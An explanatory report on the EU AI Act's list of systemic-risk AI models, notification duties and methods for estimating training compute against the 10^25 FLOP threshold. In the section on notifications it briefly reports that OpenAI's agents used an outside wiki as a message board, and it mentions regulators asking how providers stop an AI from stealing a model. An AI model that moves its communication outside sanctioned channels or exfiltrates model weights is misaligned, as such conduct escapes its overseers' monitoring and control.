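# The EU's public list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk as a source of data on AI training compute

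## Training compute, the 10^25 threshold and the shortage of public data

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the European Commission to publish and keep up to date a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose AI model is, roughly, one that can handle many different kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The label "with systemic risk" marks the Act's strictest class. Models usually enter this class because the Act presumes they belong there if their training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic. AI companies now rarely publish how many operations they used, so an official list of models above the threshold should interest people with no stake in regulation, chiefly researchers who try to measure how fast AI is growing.

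As of early December 2026, the Commission has not published a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk on its own websites. The current legal text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, sets no deadline for publishing it.

### What a FLOP count measures

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. It is a whole number with a fixed count of digits, multiplied by a power of some base. In base 10, for example, 0.00314 becomes 314 × 10^-5, though computers mostly use base 2. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on these numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page is slightly broader. It covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so it also includes storing a value.

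Modern AI models are neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer runs text through it in small fragments called tokens, has it predict each next token, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, very close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI published.

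Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. It is easily confused with FLOPS, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise, in which the final S stands for "per second". An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip since 2023, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. One such chip would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them at full speed would need about twelve days, but real chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a month or more is a fairer guess.

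### Why researchers track it

Training compute is almost the only quantity that puts a translation model from 2017 and a coding agent from 2026 on one scale. Tests of ability stop distinguishing between models as scores near the maximum, and no single test covers the whole period, but arithmetic operations can be counted the same way throughout. Compute also links AI to chips, electricity and money, which economists can count.

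*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), from the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts how many models will cross various compute thresholds by 2028. Kumar and Manning first needed a growth rate for all the computing used for AI. One estimate was 3.4-fold a year, which combines growth in the number of chips (1.35-fold), their efficiency (1.65-fold) and the share of them used for AI (1.5-fold). Their own dataset, covering 2017 to 2023, showed compute for training alone growing 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they acknowledged was subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold a year.

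The training compute of single models has grown at much the same pace. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year over the past decade, or a tenfold rise every 17 to 20 months. By their figures, about 90% of the training compute behind models released in 2023 went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The 90% is rough, because their data leave out many small models and all models that were trained but never released. Still, it is a strong reason to care about a list that covers only the biggest models, because a good record of a few dozen training runs would account for most of the compute.

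Training compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is much better than one trained with that amount in 2023. The law allows the European Commission to amend the threshold to account for algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

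Regulators still favor training compute as a measure, probably because a company knows its compute budget before a training run starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. The Biden administration also set a compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in its AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule of January 2025 that the Trump administration dropped a few months later.

### How the figures went private

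OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in 2020, in an appendix to a paper. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the compute, the hardware and even the size of the model, citing competition and safety. Most leading developers have since stopped disclosing such details too, so public information on frontier training now consists largely of outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps the main record of these, working from clues such as chip numbers, training times and costs. Kumar and Manning used its database of notable models, which they considered the most comprehensive public one, with compute values for some 450 models. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and two had passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning left the database's 2024 entries out of the data used to fit their forecast, because the database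 lags new releases by some months and that year was probably incomplete.

### The AI Act's two tiers

The Act sorts general-purpose models into an ordinary tier and a strict one. The legal test for the ordinary tier is qualitative: a model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Because this test is hard to apply, the Commission issued non-binding guidelines in 2025 (the Guidelines) that include a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission associates that amount of compute with a model of about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the dataset would be about 17 trillion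 tokens. The threshold is only a guide, since a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and a model below it may still be general enough.

The provider of such a model is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties do not apply to free and open-source models.

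The strict tier of the Act covers models with systemic risk, which are those with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, and the Commission can decide to put a model in the strict tier even if it is below the threshold. A list of these models would therefore show which models the law treats as risky, and compute would explain most of the entries but not necessarily all of them. Providers in this tier keep all the general duties and must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

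The supervisor is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Under the Act, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission.

According to the European Commission, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the obligations for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The AI Office's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which matters for anyone using the list as a historical record.

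During the year without enforcement, the AI Office depended on providers' goodwill. In March, Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, quoted an official who complained that the larger providers were hesitant to share information, even the training-content summary that the law requires. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists in September that the Commission could in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

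Providers must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources and energy used in training, which Epoch AI has to estimate. They give this documentation to the AI Office only on request. The public gets a summary of the training content, which covers data rather than compute.

Even the public summaries are patchy. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for them when enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL counted 39 summaries, thought that about 20 more models should have had one, and gave those it evaluated an average grade of C for transparency. Among Chinese developers, it found a summary only from MiniMax. If companies disclose this little when they are required to, they probably won't disclose their training compute voluntarily.

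The AI Office may not hold verified figures either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter of November 2026 in which three civil society groups, with some researchers and members of the European Parliament, pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use.

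### What a researcher would want from an official list

If the Commission published the list, it would be useful as data on the growth of AI only if it showed which models are above the 10^25 threshold, how large each one is, and when its developer trained it. Some of this information can be lost at each step between the training run and the published entry.

Even the names of the models may be hard to establish. AIAL found that Google had published one summary for a whole "family" of models, while Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for models within a family. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL could not tell whether one was the base of the other. A count of models means little without agreement on what counts as one model. The Commission declined to answer when journalists asked in September 2026 which model versions were available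 in the EU, according to a report by the German site heise that Cornelißen cites.

If the names were clear and the list complete, researchers would have a list they lack now, one that selects models by a legal rule instead of by notability, at least for models on the EU market. Epoch AI's database includes a model only if it is notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above a million dollars, or more than a million monthly users. Kumar and Manning warn that this filter biases their counts downwards, though less so near the frontier.

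Most researchers would first ask for each model's training compute. Ideally, each entry would give it in FLOP, to one or two significant digits. Without that figure, a model that barely passed 10^25 FLOP looks the same as one trained with fifty times as much compute, which makes it very hard to estimate how fast training compute is growing.

Dates matter nearly as much, because compute grows so quickly. If it grows four- or fivefold a year, dating a model six months too early or too late distorts the trend about as much as getting its training compute wrong by a factor of two. The best date would be the end of the training run, but companies seldom announce it, so researchers usually have to use the release date.

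## How a provider notifies the Commission

The AI Office can't observe training runs from outside, so it learns that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP mainly through the notification that Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires from the provider. The notification is confidential and includes the figure researchers most want, the provider's own estimate of training compute.

### What triggers the duty

A general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it, but the provider must notify the Commission only in the first case. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the duty in practice depends on Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

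Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and unless the Commission adopts new criteria, a provider must notify only if its model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or if it heavily modifies someone else's model that already has high-impact capabilities. According to the Commission's FAQ, "heavily" normally means using more than a third of the original model's training compute, or more than a third of 10^25 FLOP if the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure. Other providers below 10^25 FLOP need not notify unless the Commission has designated their model. The Commission does not currently apply the Act's literal wording, which would also oblige a company to notify a model that matched the best on the market with less compute.

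Apart from the rare notification for a heavily modified model, every notification marks the same event: a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, or its developer expects it to. This makes notifications better data than the wording of the Act suggests.

### When the two weeks begin

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". If the provider knows in advance, the deadline can fall well before the model exists.

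According to Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a developer can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because training a large model takes a lot of planning and the developer has to set aside computing resources in advance. The Commission reasons in the Guidelines that this planning happens before the large pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns its general abilities from a vast amount of data. Providers should therefore estimate a model's total training compute before they start that run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins.

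Suppose a company plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 H100 chips that run at a third of their peak speed. The chips perform about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the model passes the threshold after about 17 days and the run ends after about 87. On the Commission's reading, the company must notify by day 14, or sooner if it made its estimate well before the run. If the two weeks started only when the model passed the threshold, the company could wait until day 31. If the company spends three months after the run on further training and safety tests, a notification on day 14 arrives more than five months before the model's release.

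A provider could challenge this reading, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. According to Recital 112, providers can know before training is complete, which is a weaker claim than saying they can know before it begins. The Commission also expects a notification when a provider can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", whereas the Act requires one when the provider knows it will happen. A company with a firm plan to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have little basis for a challenge. A company that plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and may extend the run if early results are good, could argue for a much later notification date.

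The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify, which can arise before training has started. The Commission deals with this, in effect, by treating a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run rather than with its release.

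If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep counting compute during training and for as long as it develops the model. A model could therefore cross the threshold through additional training a year after its launch, and the provider would have to notify the Commission then. Most notifications should come near the start of a pre-training run, but some will come long after it ends, so a researcher cannot tell from the date alone when a company trained the model.

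### What a notification contains and who can read it

The Act requires a notification to include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. Under the Guidelines, the provider should give the compute estimate that triggered the notification, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. It should also explain how it made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information. Providers may choose their own method, and the Commission suggests basing the estimate on either the hardware or the model's architecture.

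Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most 5%, far less than the uncertainty of outside estimates. A bigger weakness is that the figure may be out of date. A provider that notifies the Commission before pre-training reports the compute it plans to use, and may then abandon the run, extend it or stop it early. The Guidelines' section on notification includes no request for a corrected figure afterwards, and Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notification if the company drops the project. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date throughout the model's life, so it should contain the actual figure, but the AI Office has to ask for it. The Office's records may therefore mix planned and final figures.

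Providers submit notifications through EU SEND, an online platform that, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, keeps submissions confidential and protects them against tampering. An earlier version of that page listed an e-mail address instead. Providers also use EU SEND to report serious incidents and request reassessments. Signatories of the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for showing compliance with the Act, also use it to submit their safety frameworks and model reports. The AI Office thus receives a model's compute figure and safety paperwork through the same platform, though possibly many months apart.

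Notifications are intended for the AI Office, a fairly small organisation where 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Nothing in Article 52 gives the public a right to see them, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets even in the public list. The AI Office could therefore hold a FLOP figure to two significant digits for every new frontier model sold in Europe while everyone else still estimated compute from chip numbers and training times.

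The Commission's handling of another kind of confidential filing suggests that outsiders can expect to learn little about notifications. In September 2026 it confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report after the company's agents used an outside wiki as a message board. The Commission's spokesman would not tell journalists when the report had arrived, Cornelißen reported. The date mattered because providers must report serious incidents without undue delay and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Outsiders would also need a notification's arrival date to tell whether a provider had met its deadline.

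### Contesting the classification

Article 52(2) allows a provider to contest the classification in exceptional cases, but the provider bears the burden of proof. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that the model is at least as capable but presents no systemic risk.

Arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities looks like the more promising course, and it should get easier with time. Under the Guidelines, the Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and takes into account how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A provider that notifies a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP today can point out that, by Epoch AI's estimates, developers were already using more than eight times as much compute in April 2025. That comparison isn't enough by itself, because the Commission also considers other factors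 that affect a model's capabilities, and the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The evidence that the Commission wants is mostly about performance. Providers should include what they know of the model's capabilities at the time, such as benchmark results. If the model doesn't exist yet, they can submit forecasts, for example from an analysis of how performance grows with scale. The Commission strongly advises them to add anything else that bears on capability:

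- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the developer selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the tools it should be able to use, and how much text it can take in at once

A provider that contests its model's classification in the notification gives the AI Office much more technical information than one that doesn't, but if the challenge succeeds, the model leaves the class that the public list covers.

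A provider will find it harder to argue that a capable model is safe. The Commission rejects any argument based on existing or planned safety measures because, in its view, safeguards reduce a systemic risk but do not change the model's classification. To escape the strict tier, a company would have to show that its model presents no systemic risk even without safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests.

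Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. It must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. According to its FAQ, the Commission may consider evidence that arrives after the notification, which matters for a provider that filed before it had a model to test. It may also set conditions for reconsidering the case.

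The provider's duties apply from the moment the model passes the threshold, even if the provider has submitted a rebuttal and the Commission has not yet decided. In the example above, the company would have to meet the strict tier's requirements on risk assessment and security from about day 17, in the middle of the run.

If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision are about to change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete or incorrect information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also still designate the model on other grounds. While the acceptance stands, the strict tier leaves out a model above 10^25 FLOP, so anyone who counts the tier's models to measure the growth of AI would need to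 know how many rebuttals had succeeded.

### Models that nobody notifies

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that its provider hasn't notified, Article 52(1) allows it to designate the model itself. DATUREX's *Recital 113* reproduces the accompanying recital, which covers both models the Commission hadn't known about and models whose providers failed to report them. According to the Guidelines, a provider that breaches the duty to notify may also have to pay a fine. Its other duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, even if the Commission designates the model later.

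The AI Office still has to find out when a provider fails to notify. Besides the Office's own monitoring, the Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the Office formal alerts about models that may pose systemic risk. In early August 2026 the European Commission said the 60-member panel had "recently held its first meeting", so it can't have done much to catch missing notifications in the first year of the duty. By then the AI Office had also launched a tool through which people who work with providers can securely report violations, and a separate channel for companies that build on the providers' models.

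The whistleblower tool may be the more important one for borderline models. Outside experts can estimate training compute, but an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two is only enough when it is far from the threshold. If the best guess for a model is 10^26 FLOP, the model is above the threshold even if the true figure is half that. If the best guess is 1.3 × 10^25, nobody outside the company can be sure, but an employee with access to the training logs could be.

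### How the duty has worked so far

Providers already had to notify the Commission during the year without enforcement. The Commission was lenient that year, promising to treat companies that had signed the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out everything in it, and encouraging informal contact while models were still in training. It was less lenient about notification, which it called "straightforward" in its FAQ, and it told providers to send theirs "without any further delay". This wording suggests that some were already late, though the Commission didn't name any or say how many.

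According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office received information from providers during the year and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how to improve their assessment and reduction of risks. The AI Office regards these talks as its first choice and planned to continue or even intensify them after August 2026, using its formal powers only when talks aren't enough. Mätzler, whose clients took part in the talks, found the approach "very cooperative".

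In March 2026, an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). That is discouraging for anyone interested in compute, since the larger providers train most of the models above 10^25 FLOP. But the official was talking about information in general and gave the training-content summary as an example, so a company could have notified its models on time and still been slow to share other information.

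As of early December 2026, the Commission has not published the number of notifications it has received, and its account of the first year does not give the number of contested classifications. Even a total number of notifications, without names, would let researchers estimate how many models they were missing by comparing it with their own counts of recent models above the threshold. They would have to leave out the older models that have longer to comply.

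In August 2026 the AI Office turned to its formal powers, with what it titled a "Simple request for information". In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions. They covered:

- how providers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
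- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after its release

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety questions, but said some providers received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen reported that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact, and that the Commission had not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received them. According to Uuk, the Commission put further questions to both companies in November, asking how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

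The reported topics include neither training compute nor missing notifications. The closest is Mätzler's inference from the August requests that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. The public record doesn't show whether the AI Office is satisfied with the notifications it has or had more urgent concerns during a summer of security incidents.

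A provider that ignores a formal request is likely to receive another one and then a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it. Before it orders a provider to take any measure, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments.

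Cornelißen points out that providers also risk fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. These fines may matter more for the quality of the compute figures than the fine for failing to notify. A company can hardly conceal that a leading model used far more than 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Office mostly has to trust the company on whether it used 4 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^25. The AI Office can check by requesting the technical documentation behind the figure, and a company that had misstated its compute would then have to correct the number or risk a fine for repeating it.

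## How training compute is counted against the threshold

The compute figure in a notification is the provider's own estimate, and the AI Act contains little guidance on how to make it. Article 51(2) bases the threshold on the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Under Recital 111, this covers the activities and methods intended to make a model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning (further training on smaller, more specialised data). The European Commission provided most of the detail in July 2025 in an annex to the Guidelines, which suggests two estimation methods, one based on the model's design and one on the chips used to train it.

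### Counting from the model

Training on a batch of text takes a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, in which the software works out how to change each parameter. The architecture method multiplies the number of these full passes by the number of operations in each. For a large, dense transformer, meaning a language model of the usual design that uses all its parameters on every token, this reduces to the rule of thumb behind the GPT-3 figure above:

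C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. D includes repeated passes over the same data, so in one of the Commission's worked examples, a model that goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of about 10 trillion.

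Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a convenient test case because Meta disclosed both inputs, 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the model's pre-training. It is one of six studies by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the Commission says the experts' work informed the Guidelines.

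Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, pass each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, meaning those each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, if only the active parameters are counted, and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold, if all of them are.

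### Counting from the chips

The hardware method requires no knowledge of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is their average utilisation, the share of that peak they achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results.

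A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 35% of an H100's peak, would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take this cluster about 165 days. The model would pass the threshold after about 3.3 days, with 98% of the run remaining.

A company knows how many chips it ran, for how long and at what rated speed, but utilisation is harder to determine. According to Erben and colleagues, it is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. For the cluster above, that range gives a total of between 2.9 × 10^26 and 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP after 165 days. A company that logs its utilisation can calculate the total much more precisely, but outsiders and companies still planning a run have to guess the utilisation.

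Some smaller developers have published calculations to show that their models fall below the threshold, and their utilisation figures differ widely. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the chips ran at 21% of peak in pre-training and well below 10% in post-training, with a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. *Thomson* (2026) reports utilisation of 85% in one long-sequence stage and 56% in a later one. The larger Thomson model used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, about 2.2 times the estimate obtained by assuming 30% utilisation throughout.

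A figure of 85% seems inconsistent with the usual range, possibly because "GPU utilisation" has two meanings. Monitoring software often reports the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, which can be close to 100% even when the chip performs a small fraction of its peak arithmetic. The formula requires the share of peak arithmetic. The Annex asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it, so a provider that used the share of active time could overstate its compute several times over.

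Providers count every operation equally, whatever its precision (the number of bits used to represent each number). Halving the bits typically doubles a chip's speed, so a company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform about twice as many FLOP in the same time on the same hardware. Equal counting is still reasonable. Erben and colleagues note that, at the same FLOP count, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

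The two methods often give different estimates. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with wide variation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two are roughly consistent. Its 16,384 H100 chips, at 40% utilisation, would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the two to four months that large training runs usually last.

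Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). A large gap between the two would also be a warning sign. The Commission asks for only one estimate, and there is no common standard for calculating it. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps updated. Figures from different companies may therefore not be strictly comparable.

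### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives examples rather than a complete list because training methods change too fast.

| Compute spent on | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
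| Training other models whose weights (parameters) the provider merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

Fine-tuning was the least surprising inclusion in the Guidelines. Before they were published, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) had concluded from Recital 111 that fine-tuning probably counted in the EU, whereas the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI had left the question open.

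Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model produces, is more contested. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. The provider counts none of this compute if the data is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding reusable synthetic data because it could train any model, though they acknowledged that Recital 111 explicitly mentions synthetic data.

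They also proposed a more lenient rule for models built from existing ones. If a company combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, the rule would by default count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP. On a plain reading of the Annex, the total is 10^26 FLOP.

A model can also have two official compute totals. For the ordinary tier, which has a guide value of 10^23 FLOP, providers count only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters, but they use the wider count to determine whether it belongs in the strict tier.

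### Reinforcement learning and distillation

These rules matter most for models that owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The Annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but the attempts are in effect private synthetic data and clearly contribute to capability. The compute used to generate them, including the failed ones, should therefore count.

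A provider that applied 6 × P × D only to the text the model learned from would miss most of this compute. Suppose a model writes 100 equally long answers and learns from ten. Writing takes only the forward pass, at about two FLOP per parameter per token, so writing the 100 answers takes 200 units of compute and learning from ten of them takes 60. The formula would count only 60 of the 260 units, or 23%. The imbalance can be far greater. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used more than 500 times as much compute to generate each move as to learn from it.

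Until recently, counting post-training compute hardly affected the total. Erben and colleagues roughly estimated that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for R1, its early-2025 reasoning model, on post-training. The Commission also treats later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, so any further training by the provider adds to that model's total.

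The hardware method works better for reinforcement learning because it counts all the computation the chips did, but only if the provider measures utilisation separately for each stage. If a provider assumed 21% utilisation throughout training but its chips ran at 7% during reinforcement learning, it would overstate the compute for that stage threefold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, lowers the count. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the small model's total, but the compute used to generate private training data with the larger model does, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ.

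Suppose a parent model with 10^12 active parameters took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Using it to generate 10^12 tokens for a student model takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the student has 5 × 10^10 active parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens in all, its training takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the threshold and 1% of the parent's training compute, though the student may have gained much of the parent's ability. If the developer had instead built the student from the parent's weights, the parent's compute would also count, and the student would be far above the threshold.

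### The 30% margin

An estimate is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

If a provider estimates its model's training compute at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.63 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin, so the model might be on either side of the threshold. If every value in that range were equally likely, the chance that the model was above the threshold would be a little under a third. Any estimate between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 also leaves it unclear which side the model is on.

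If a provider's compute estimate is below the threshold but its margin of error extends above it, the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission yet. But the legal presumption depends on the compute actually used, so even a careful provider could have a model in the systemic-risk category without knowing it. The Annex has no rule for such estimates.

The choice of method can also decide whether a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the same training run could come out at 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP by one and 1.2 × 10^25 by the other. A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to prefer the lower figure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing compute rules include no independent technical mechanism for checking the reported figures.

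The margin of error matters much less far from the threshold. If training compute grows four- or fivefold a year, a 30% error equals only two or three months of growth, which researchers could tolerate.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, but that link has weakened. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, yet counts it among models near the state of the art as of August 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above a lower threshold, 10^24 FLOP.

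Post-training can also improve a model a lot with very little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 68% on a test of school mathematics, up from 45%, after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute.

A model can also solve harder problems if it uses more compute to work through them before answering, with no change to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds do not cover this kind of computing, called inference.

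The opposite complaint is that the threshold catches too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months, although it reflects the technology of 2023. A fixed threshold can include large models that are no longer remarkable while missing remarkable small ones.

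The main defence of compute is that it only needs to work as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the Joint Research Centre study, that compute was the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve further scrutiny. Their reasons were that it correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it.

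Heim also co-wrote the later study, so the two are not independent, but the later one has more data. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. Developers have also tended to use efficiency gains to train bigger models rather than to cut budgets, which keeps the largest runs near the frontier. Compute correlates less strongly with average performance across many tasks, and it is a poor guide to performance on any single task. Erben and colleagues conclude that a threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP to do this.

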